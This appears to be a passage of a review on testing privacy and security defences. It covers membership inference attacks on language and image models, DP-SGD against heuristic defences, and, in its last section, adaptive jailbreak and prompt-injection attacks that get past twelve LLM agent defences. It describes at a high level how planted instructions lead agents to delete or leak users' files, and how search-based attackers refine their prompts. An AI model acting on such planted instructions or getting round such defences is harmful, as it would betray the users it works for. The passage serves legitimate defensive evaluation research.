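Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to about a billion parameters, on texts from C4, a public collection of web pages. For each attack, they took a pool of texts twice the size of the training set and trained each model on a random half, so only chance determined which texts were members. The table shows LiRA's results on models trained once on the recommended amount of data.

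| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing at every model size, so these models do leak information about which texts they trained on. It would have been wrong to conclude from the attacks that use less compute that there was nothing to find. But LiRA's AUC never reached 0.7, and at around a billion parameters it was only 0.553. This roughly supports what the results of the other attacks had suggested, that it is hard to identify a single text when a model has trained on it only once.

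The attack's AUC rises when a model trains on the same data more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained the 44-million-parameter model with two passes over half its training set, which kept the total number of tokens the same. AUC had been 0.620 with one pass over the full set. With the half set, it was 0.628 after the first pass, or *epoch*, and 0.744 after the second, though the second epoch did not noticeably help the attack at very low false positive rates. A 140-million-parameter model trained on only about 524,000 texts had an AUC of 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two and close to 1 after thirteen. The single-epoch figures therefore offer little reassurance to a developer who trains repeatedly on a small set of sensitive records.

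Hayes and colleagues did not run the low-compute attacks on their own models, and relied on other papers for evidence of how well those attacks perform. Banaei and colleagues ran both the low-compute and the strong attacks on the same model, OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters and which the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data and recipe. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the official training with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, was a nearly ideal reference model.

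On documents that the model had trained on once, the attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, the score for guessing. Using the official run as the reference gave an AUC of 0.767, at least 3.8 times as far above chance as any of them. No real attacker would have that reference, but a patient attacker with the training recipe could produce one trained on the same data in a different order, which kept 92% of the advantage. Repeating only the last stage of training takes about one-eightieth as many tokens as the model's main training.

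Even so, with one threshold for all sources and a false positive rate of 1%, the attack using the ideal reference identified only 3.8% of members. The attacks that need less compute were more misleading about groups of documents than about single documents. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% false positive rate. A publisher with a few dozen articles might therefore have good evidence even though an author with one article would have almost none, if the publisher also has comparable articles that the model did not train on.

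### When more reference models stop helping

To support their choice of 128 reference models, Hayes and colleagues published the results of attacking the 140-million-parameter model with increasing numbers of them. Going from 1 to 8 reference models raised AUC by 13.3% in relative terms, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by a further 7.6%. Doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, or about 0.001 in AUC.

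This is a good way to justify a limited attack budget. It resembles the advice to double the number of attack steps against an image classifier and see whether the attack improves. Readers can see how much computation stopping saved and roughly how much it weakened the attack. A team that can train only eight reference models could publish the same curve for one, two, four and eight models. If the curve was still rising steeply at eight, readers would know that the reported leakage was probably too low.

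The flat curve shows only that scaling up the same attack brings little benefit. Hayes and colleagues ran the detailed test at one model size and assumed that 128 reference models would be enough for the others. They also measured AUC, which can level off while the true positive rate at very low false positive rates is still improving.

Researchers who can train only a handful of reference models should consider the robust membership inference attack, or RMIA, before a cut-down LiRA. RMIA divides the target's confidence on a text by the average confidence of the reference models. It then does the same for many other texts, and scores the text by how many of them have a lower ratio, usually by a set margin. With 4 reference models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 against LiRA's 0.594. LiRA did better with just one or two, and led by 0.678 to 0.658 with 64. RMIA is also limited at low false positive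 rates, because a comparison with 10,000 other texts can't separate rates much below one in 10,000.

An attack's success also depends on what it measures. When Hayes and colleagues gave LiRA the models' raw scores, averaged over each text, instead of the loss, AUC fell from 0.678 to 0.576. Banaei and colleagues raised the share of members caught from 3.8% to 8.8% by adjusting the comparison token by token. This weakens the claim by Hayes and colleagues that their results set an upper bound on what cheaper attacks can achieve, because LiRA reduces a whole text to one average and a cheaper attack might make better use of the individual tokens.

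### LiRA under realistic conditions

Jebreel and colleagues argued that LiRA's published results overstate leakage, at a time when researchers on language models were asking whether they had underestimated it by skipping LiRA. They trained 256 shadow models for each setting, as in the original evaluation, but changed four of that evaluation's assumptions.

They started with the usual target models, which fit their training data far too closely. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average loss on new images was 71 times that on training images. Standard measures against overfitting cut this ratio to 1.9 without reducing accuracy. The share of members that online LiRA caught at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. When the developers also started from a model already trained on other images, the share fell to 0.5%.

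They then took away information that a real attacker would lack. Earlier evaluations chose the decision threshold by looking at the target's scores on records whose membership the testers already knew. Jebreel and colleagues set it from the shadow models alone. They also stopped assuming that half of all candidate records are members. If the true share is π, the proportion of the attacker's accusations that are correct, called *precision*, is

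π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With measures against overfitting and a true share of 1%, LiRA's average precision on CIFAR-10 was 67%, whereas the usual method of evaluation gave 100%.

Finally, they repeated the whole attack twelve times, changing only the random seed. LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all twelve. Its ranking of images from most to least exposed was much more stable, so an auditor can learn more from the ranking than from a list of supposedly vulnerable records.

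All of these experiments used images or tables of data, and many of the models trained on their data dozens of times. The 10.3% result depends on more overfitting than a language model is likely to show after one epoch, but the point about precision also applies to language models. With the OLMo experiment's true positive rate of 3.8% and false positive rate of 1%, an accusation would be correct 79% of the time if half the candidates were members, but less than 4% of the time if 1% were. Hayes and colleagues also used equal numbers of members and non-members, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled how to set the false positive rate in practice.

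This does not justify leaving LiRA out. Jebreel and colleagues expect the same conditions to hurt weaker attacks too, and an auditor who wants a cautious estimate, or who is testing a defence, has good reason to make generous assumptions about the attacker. Researchers who compare a new attack with LiRA have to give both the same information. If only one attack can use the target's own scores to set its threshold, the comparison is weak evidence of which is stronger.

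### Cheaper attacks in 2026

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls LiRA the primary benchmark for modern membership inference. A paper that offers a method that needs less compute should therefore either run LiRA or explain why it didn't.

Preen and Smith (2026) ran the attack in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*. They tested whether statistics computed from a network's parameters alone could predict how much it leaks, so that secure research centres could screen many models quickly. They trained small networks of varying depth and width on two data sets and attacked them using online LiRA with 64 shadow models. One of their statistics tracked LiRA's AUC more closely than the gap between training and test performance, the usual quick indicator. The test doesn't show that the statistic works on large models, but it lets readers see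 how well it tracks the attack on models small enough to run both.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents EZ-MIA, an attack on *fine-tuned* models, meaning models trained further on a smaller and often private set of texts. EZ-MIA compares the fine-tuned model with the original, but only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Across those tokens, it divides the total increase in the correct token's log-probability by the total decrease. The attack trains no models. On GPT-2 and a set of encyclopaedia articles, it identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while the best of the five other attacks identified 17.5%.

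Ilić and colleagues call LiRA the "gold standard" for high-precision inference but leave it out of their main comparison of attacks. They instead use a single comparison between the target and the original model, which they describe as following the LiRA framework. They explain in the introduction that LiRA takes too much compute or needs unrealistic access to data. They do not mention the omission in the limitations section.

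The argument about computing time is weak here. Fine-tuning and evaluating a model took Ilić and colleagues less than an hour on one processor in each setting. At that rate, sixteen reference models would take less than a day and 128 less than five and a half days. The argument about access is better, since EZ-MIA works without data like the target's training data. But Ilić and colleagues also recommend EZ-MIA to organisations that want to audit their own models, and those organisations have that data.

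Their single comparison may also be a poor substitute. In the OLMo experiment, a test that used the checkpoint from before the final training stage needed 87 pairs of documents to match what a test with a retrained reference could do with 14. That was a different kind of training, so the gap may not be the same size for fine-tuning.

EZ-MIA caught many members, and that finding holds even without the omitted attack. The omission could affect the claim that EZ-MIA is the best attack available, but it matters more for the advice on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small number of added parameters. On GPT-2 with a set of news articles, EZ-MIA caught 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning but only 1.5% after LoRA, and Ilić and colleagues present LoRA as substantial protection. That conclusion most needed a second strong attack because it relies on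 an attack failing. LoRA may well reduce leakage, but an attack using reference models might have revealed more of the leakage that remains.

### Larger models

None of these experiments shows how much a frontier model leaks, and Hayes and colleagues found no steady trend to extrapolate from. AUC was lower at a billion parameters than at 85 million, with a gap at 489 million that they could not fully explain. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, LiRA identified more members as the models grew. A developer's choice of training data could therefore matter as much as model size.

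Training recipes also differ in how many tokens they use per parameter. OLMo 2 1B had already processed 4 trillion tokens before its final stage, or about 4,000 per parameter instead of 20. Popular texts also appear many times on the web, so an attack's average result on texts that appeared once in training is a poor guide to its result on popular ones. Banaei and colleagues found that with four to eight insertions of the same paper, their comparison went from missing most such papers to catching most of them at a 1% false positive rate.

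Membership also doesn't show that an attacker could recover the text. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were in it. Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the most exposed of these would take more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

Outsiders can't repeat this work on a commercial model whose data and training method are secret. Its developer could, but training 128 reference models would cost 128 times as much as training the original. The developer could spend far less by repeating only the final stage of training with a random selection of documents added, as Banaei and colleagues did.

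## Privacy defences compared with a weak version of their rival

Some methods of hiding who is in a model's training data come with a mathematical guarantee, but they usually make the model less accurate. Researchers have therefore proposed many defences without a guarantee, claiming that these protect people well enough and keep the model more accurate. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested five such defences. They found that earlier evaluations had used weak attacks, reported averages that hid the worst leaks, and compared new defences with a poor version of the method that has the guarantee.

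### What differential privacy promises

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ by a single record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) in E] + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. If E is all the results that would lead an attacker to say that the record was in the training data, the formula limits the attacker's true positive rate on that record to exp(ε) times the false positive rate, plus δ. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.27% for ε = 1 and 5.5% for ε = 4. For ε = 8 the formula gives about 300%, which is no limit, but at a false positive rate of 0.001% it gives about 3%. The guarantee covers every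 record and every attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

Developers usually get this guarantee from DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. In ordinary training, the program works out how each example in a batch would change the model's parameters, and applies the average. DP-SGD makes two changes:

1. It shortens, or *clips*, each example's gradient to a maximum length C.
2. It adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before updating the model.

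With a batch of B examples whose gradients are gᵢ, the model moves against

(1/B) · [Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise with standard deviation σC].

A mislabelled photograph might have a gradient 50 times the maximum length. After clipping, the photograph can affect the model no more than any other example can, and the noise helps to hide the remaining effect.

More noise lowers ε but also lowers accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from 2022 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The best accuracy at ε ≈ 1 was 60%, and accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8, whereas models trained without privacy protection exceed 99%.

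A defence without a guarantee is supported only by test results, so it needs some advantage over DP-SGD. Papers proposing such defences usually claim higher accuracy at a tolerable level of leakage. Aerni and colleagues found that few instead claim to need less computation.

### A baseline in name only

Authors can put DP-SGD in their results table and still leave out the comparison readers need. They may run the original 2016 version, although later techniques make it considerably more accurate for the same privacy guarantee. They may tune their own method carefully but use poor settings for DP-SGD. Or they may run DP-SGD at an *operating point* (a balance between accuracy and privacy) that isn't comparable with that of their own method. If DP-SGD has 75% accuracy and low leakage while the new defence has 90% accuracy and higher leakage, readers can't tell which would leak less at 90% accuracy.

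According to Aerni and colleagues, none of the original evaluations of the five defences they studied included a DP-SGD baseline with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is a fair criticism of the three defences whose authors had tested them against membership inference. It applies less to the other two, because one was never explicitly a defence against membership inference and Aerni and colleagues knew of no earlier membership inference test of the other.

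A reviewer can easily miss this kind of omission, because the paper does include a comparison with DP-SGD. To catch it, the reviewer has to check which version of DP-SGD was used, its settings and its accuracy.

### One person exposed, and a good score

Aerni and colleagues invented a deliberately useless defence, "name and shame", to show what is wrong with averaged results. It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 otherwise, so that person has no privacy and everyone else has complete privacy.

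The usual test lets an attacker guess about every record in a data set D, half of which is in the training data. Against name and shame, averaged over random choices of that half,

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and |D| is the number of records. With 50,000 records and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker catches at most 0.102% of members, barely more than by guessing. With five million records, the figure falls to 0.10002%. The defence gets a better score simply because the testers added people whom it was already protecting.

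Since LiRA appeared, careful researchers have measured the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. This shows what share of people an attacker can confidently identify, but a patient who wants to know whether she is one of them cannot learn that from the rate.

The same effect appears in ordinary data. Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members overall, but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images included a bird on a car, a boat on land and some people labelled "truck".

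Few researchers can train 20,000 models to test one defence, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 *canaries*, records chosen to be as exposed as the worst real ones, and trained 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries. This gave 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% meant 16 false alarms. The result depended heavily on the choice of canary. Randomly chosen images would have given about 4% again, and even the 500 most exposed real images gave only 63%. Randomly mislabelled images came close to 99.9%.

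### Five defences tested again

Aerni and colleagues then adapted their attacks and canaries to each defence:

- HAMP trains a model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones that keep the possible labels in the same order. This defeats attacks that rely on confidence. Aerni and colleagues instead checked whether the model gave the right label to 18 shifted or flipped copies of each image.
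- RelaxLoss stops the average loss on the training data from falling too low. Standard LiRA with mislabelled canaries was enough.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns from their predictions, using for each record only models that did not train on it. The canaries were mislabelled images with duplicates.
- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic images, labelled by a model that trained on the real ones. Mislabelled canaries worked here too.
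- Self-supervised learning trains a network to recognise image features without using labels, then adds a simple classifier. Aerni and colleagues attacked the feature network directly and used canaries from a different image collection. They tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

The SELENA paper proves that the 25 models reveal nothing about a record to someone who queries only that record, but the proof does not cover queries on similar records. A model trained on a cat labelled "dog" is likely to call a near-identical cat a dog too, and the final model can learn the mistake from the second picture. The attack detected 13.8% of canaries when they were only mislabelled, and 52.7% when duplicates were added. Those duplicates were in the training data only half the time, and when Aerni and colleagues always included them, the attack detected 99.7%. CIFAR-10 contains some records like these,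 including a bird labelled "airplane" that closely resembles another bird, although the SELENA paper considered them unlikely in practice.

Aerni and colleagues tuned the defences that had privacy settings to leak as little as possible while keeping at least 88% accuracy. They tuned the modern version of DP-SGD the same way and also tried two settings with higher accuracy. The table is sorted by accuracy, and both leakage columns give the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

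| Method | Accuracy | Standard LiRA, random images | Adapted attack, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
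| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |

Measured leakage rose by a factor of 7 to 56 for the defences without guarantees. Data-free distillation, which had looked the safest of them, turned out to be the second worst, after RelaxLoss.

At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as HAMP. At 91%, it leaked less than a fifth as much as SELENA, although SELENA was nearly two points more accurate. But when Aerni and colleagues raised DP-SGD's accuracy to nearly 92%, SELENA was more accurate and leaked less. They consider neither defence suitable for critical uses at that level. The finding therefore applies to one data set and to accuracies up to about 91%, and Aerni and colleagues do not claim that DP-SGD is best everywhere.

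The test was also somewhat uneven. Aerni and colleagues designed special attacks or canaries for several of the rivals, but they attacked DP-SGD with standard LiRA and three general kinds of canary, because they knew of no better attack for someone who sees only the finished model. They did not try SELENA's duplicated canaries on it. They did disclose that they left out images altered to fool the model, explaining that using many of these at once would train the model to resist them. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) later found that canaries designed by optimisation work significantly better against DP-SGD than standard ones, so the figures for DP-SGD may be too low. However, a better attack would have to catch ten times as many canaries to bring DP-SGD level with HAMP at 88% accuracy, and HAMP's figure may also be too low.

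### When the guarantee is vacuous

Researchers proposing a rival defence could object that the tuned baseline is DP-SGD in name only. The medium-accuracy version has an ε of about 3,558, and the high-accuracy version has an ε of about 180 million. These guarantees don't rule out any realistic attack, so the baseline seems to have lost the meaningful privacy guarantee that set DP-SGD apart.

Aerni and colleagues reply that the rival defences have no guarantee either. If those defences may be judged on test results alone, DP-SGD should be judged the same way. Many people already use it this way, and some deployed systems have an ε of around 50. Cryptographers likewise rely on the AES cipher, although nobody has reduced its security to a well-understood mathematical problem. The reply is convincing when the claim is a better balance of accuracy and measured leakage. But a hospital that needs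 a provable limit can use neither the tuned baseline nor its rivals.

DP-SGD can still protect people at these settings, partly because clipping helps even without noise. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that clipping alone significantly reduced both the success of its attack and the model's accuracy.

An attack can also provide a lower limit on ε. Ignoring δ, a true positive rate of 2.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1% suggests that ε is at least ln(27), or about 3.3. The proof shows only that ε is at most 3,558, so the true value could be almost anywhere in between. It would be rash to assume that it is close to 3.3, because Modi and colleagues note that, in many settings, researchers have found attacks that raise the lower limit to within 30% of the proven upper limit. Authors who use such a baseline should therefore state its ε, so that readers do not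 take the term "differential privacy" as a guarantee in itself.

### Practice since 2024

Some newer papers avoid these mistakes. Modi and colleagues built their defence on top of DP-SGD instead of competing with it. It removes unusual records during training and provably keeps DP-SGD's privacy guarantee. They compared it with unfiltered DP-SGD and designed canaries to get past the filter. Their attacks often found almost no leakage, which they say means either that the method is more private or that existing attacks miss the leakage.

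*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, which shares two authors with the 2024 study, uses the same model designs and training methods. It covers three image collections instead of one, with 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 newly trained models in each setting, and tests attacks on both RelaxLoss and DP-SGD. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) tests a new defence on 24 especially vulnerable records against attackers who know how the defence works.

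Testers have also begun to run DP-SGD at more than one setting. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) calls for tests at several stated values of ε. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) tries four noise levels, including one with an ε above 100,000 and one with an ε of about 6 to 9. At the latter, all its attacks perform close to random guessing. By contrast, *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) compares other defences with differential privacy at a single setting, ε = 4.95, using AUC and another averaged measure, although it also studies which records remain vulnerable.

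Forough and Haddadi (2025) still follow the old pattern in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*. They propose adding noise to a model's outputs, with more noise where the model is more confident. They criticise DP-SGD for reducing accuracy but do not run it. They compare their method with HAMP, RelaxLoss, SELENA and two defences that Aerni and colleagues had skipped because other researchers had already got round them. They measure each attack's share of correct guesses over all records, and their version of LiRA uses five reference models trained without the defence. In this test HAMP appears perfect, with every attack at 50% on CIFAR-10. Forough and Haddadi disclose that their own method offers no protection against attacks that use only the predicted label, the kind that exposed HAMP's weakness.

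The paper's defence works on a finished model without retraining, an advantage it would have kept in a comparison with DP-SGD. The paper's objection to DP-SGD's accuracy is weaker. Its own undefended CIFAR-10 model was 78.75% accurate, and by 2022 other researchers had passed 80% with DP-SGD at an ε of about 8, though with different networks.

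## Language-model defences tested without adaptive attackers

People attack language models in two main ways. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to make a model do something its developer has forbidden, such as helping to build a weapon. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for an honest user. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an *agent*, meaning that it can use tools. An agent that obeys the planted text might delete the user's files or send them to a stranger.

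Researchers who propose language-model defences often test them on a fixed set of prompts that worked on earlier models. Others run a standard automated attack with a small budget and do not adapt it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider this worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. They put more effort into attacking twelve defences and succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

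### The price of a strong attack

Against image classifiers, a short program such as PGD usually does better than any human attacker, because it can follow the gradient by changing each pixel slightly. Text can't be adjusted this finely, because an attacker has to replace one whole token with another, and a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the standard attempt to carry the gradient method over to text. It uses gradients to guess which replacement tokens might help, then tries the candidates on the model and keeps the best. In its usual form it takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, so it needs

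500 × 512 = 256,000 queries

to produce one suffix of 20 tokens. Authors who wanted a separate suffix for each of 100 test prompts would need 25.6 million queries.

Researchers have good reason to hesitate before running GCG, but it isn't the strongest attack. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. They also note that skilled people routinely find attacks where automated methods fail. The strongest known attack on a language model may therefore be manual work by a patient person, which researchers cannot download or look up a price for.

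Researchers had evidence of the problem before the twelve-defence study. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences for agents and got past all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and their paper is part of the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, a leading security conference. They chose defences of four types: protective instructions added to the prompt, training that teaches the model to resist known attacks, separate detectors that screen text, and hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

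All their attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. What differs is who or what makes the proposals:

- A gradient method, in this case GCG, which they used against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model trains on the scores of its own attempts. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case.
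- Search, in which a language model rewrites the more promising earlier attempts. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
- People. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

They ran only the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. For the defences against prompt injection, they mostly used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents, which comes with its own static attacks. The table gives some of the results for search, on 80 scenarios, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

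| Model | Defence | Tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% |
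| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% |

In the original evaluation of Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore instructions in outside material, AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. A search-based attack succeeded 96% of the time. PIGuard, a detector, resisted attacks best of the twelve defences, but with Gemini it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even their limited resistance if tuned to produce an acceptable number of false alarms.

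The rows for GPT-5 Mini show why a static score can be meaningless. The static attack never worked on this model, even without a defence, so any defence would have scored perfectly, including one that did nothing.

Those rows also complicate the paper's conclusion that defences based on prompt wording add no robustness. Spotlighting, which marks off part of the text with special symbols, reduced search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to close most of this gap. They may be right, since search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs, but they did not test it.

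At least one human tester succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and search attempted, while search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and search had one attempt at it. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than search. A single skilled tester may therefore do no better than a good program, but a large group is likely to include someone who succeeds.

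Later tests also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, but the effect was smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers seven of the same defences on small models. On a four-billion-parameter model, the highest success rate averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The attackers may have been weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues, or the small models may have behaved differently. Either way, readers cannot judge an attack's strength from the label "adaptive".

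### The defences nobody has broken yet

Nasr and colleagues did not test "plan-then-execute" defences, such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides what to do before it reads any outside material. They explain in an appendix that their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, because planted text cannot change a plan that already exists. They add that such defences suit only some tasks, and that a fair test would need scenarios in which the plan depends partly on what the agent reads.

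The explanation is reasonable. The study shows that twelve defences failed, but it provides little evidence about a class of defence that its attacks were poorly suited to. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for CaMeL and other systems that control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker in this test knows the defence's rules and designs attacks around them. According to the paper, it is still unknown whether such defences would survive a strong attack of this kind.

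*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups with an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets, learning from each failure. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter outside the model, written in ordinary program code, checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, it is easier for a program to find a known secret in an answer than to recognise a payment that the user never wanted.

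### What the original papers tested

Not all of these defences were tested carelessly. According to Nasr and colleagues, the paper on Data Sentinel, a detector with a hidden check, reported that it missed almost no attacks when tested against GCG and some hand-designed adaptive attacks. Attacks using reinforcement learning still got past the detector in every case. As with the thirteen image defences, the original tests included adaptive attacks, but not the right ones.

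*MELON* (2025) presents a defence that runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral one. If the agent tries to use a tool in a similar way both times, the instruction probably came from the outside material, and MELON raises an alarm. Nasr and colleagues point out that the defence relies on the attacker not knowing the neutral request, whose wording is in an appendix to the MELON paper. An operator could easily change the wording, but that would help little, because on Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% with full knowledge of it.

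*InjecGuard* (2024), which appears to be an earlier version of the PIGuard paper, is largely about false alarms. It shows that existing detectors reject harmless sentences because they contain a single word such as "ignore". But an evaluation designed to measure false alarms can leave readers with little idea of how well the detector works against an attacker who avoids such words.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) are the most open about what they leave out of *Meta-SecAlign*. In a revised version of the paper, they exclude jailbreaks because they assume an honest user. They also assume that the attacker can't get text into the part of the input reserved for trusted messages. They do not compare their method with detectors, filters or limits on an agent's actions, since developers can combine these with a trained model. They describe the work as "an initial step" and not a solution.

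In their abstract, Chen and colleagues claim better security than an earlier training method against "various static and GCG adaptive attacks". Naming GCG helps readers who know that attack judge the claim. The word "adaptive" is less helpful, because Chen and colleagues use it for an attack that optimises its text against the defended model, whereas Nasr and colleagues do not count a general-purpose attack as adaptive unless somebody has modified it for the defence. Authors can avoid this confusion by stating which attack they ran and what they changed in it.

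### How much may the attacker spend?

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that some systems are secure in practice because an attack would need more computation than anyone has. But they argue that a defence lacks that kind of security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

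*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) instead limits the number of queries. Luo and Han tested 19 jailbreak attacks and 15 defences, and gave every attack within a group the same number of queries to the target model, from 5 to 80 depending on the group. They reason that real attackers pay for queries and that a long run of suspicious queries may get them noticed.

Giving every attack the same number of tries also keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of extra tries for a better attack. Luo and Han included a baseline that repeats the harmful request without any disguise. On Vicuna, an older open model, this got a harmful answer for 58% of requests within 5 tries, 83% within 15, 94% within 36 and 98% within 80.

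The best argument for a limited budget is that buyers have to choose between imperfect defences. If every defence fails against an unlimited attacker, buyers cannot use an unlimited test to find out which one would hinder a real attacker most. In one scenario of the human competition, for example, 11.1% of people's submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked without a defence, but only 0.4% worked with MELON. People still got through, but each attempt was about 28 times less likely to succeed. The benefit depended on the model, though. With GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it.

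The best reply is that a query limit covers only part of an attacker's work. Luo and Han count only queries to the target, so an attacker can prepare for as long as he likes on his own copy of another model, and can run all 256,000 of GCG's queries there. Once someone finds a working attack, others can also reuse it with almost no extra work.

The limit may matter less than the dispute suggests. For seven defences on four models each, Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries that search needed when it succeeded. The medians ranged from 13 to 110 and were at most 80 in 24 of the 28 combinations, so search capped at 80 queries would still have achieved at least half of its successes in those 24. These were prompt injections, not jailbreaks, so the figures don't transfer directly to CASCADE. But they suggest that an attacker who learns from each attempt can do a lot of damage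 with few queries.

CASCADE's more serious limitation is how Luo and Han chose their attacks. From four of their five groups of attacks, they picked the one or two that worked best on undefended models, which gave them five attacks in all. This may exclude attacks that would beat a particular defence. They disclose this and explain that choosing attacks to suit each defence could look like cherry-picking, and that running every attack against every defence would cost too much. They also say they tested few of the strongest commercial models because attacks on these almost always failed in pilot runs, companies may tighten the filters on accounts that break their rules, and the queries are expensive.

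Readers therefore know how to interpret the main result. One combination of defences cut the success of the five chosen attacks by an average of 97.4%, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat it. Nasr and colleagues report that adaptive attacks on agents still worked against several detectors combined.

Luo and Han, who both work at a university, used about 2,200 processor-hours for all their CASCADE experiments, or about what 92 processors provide in a day. An attack that takes a day on a cluster is therefore within reach of some academic groups, and certainly of a determined criminal.

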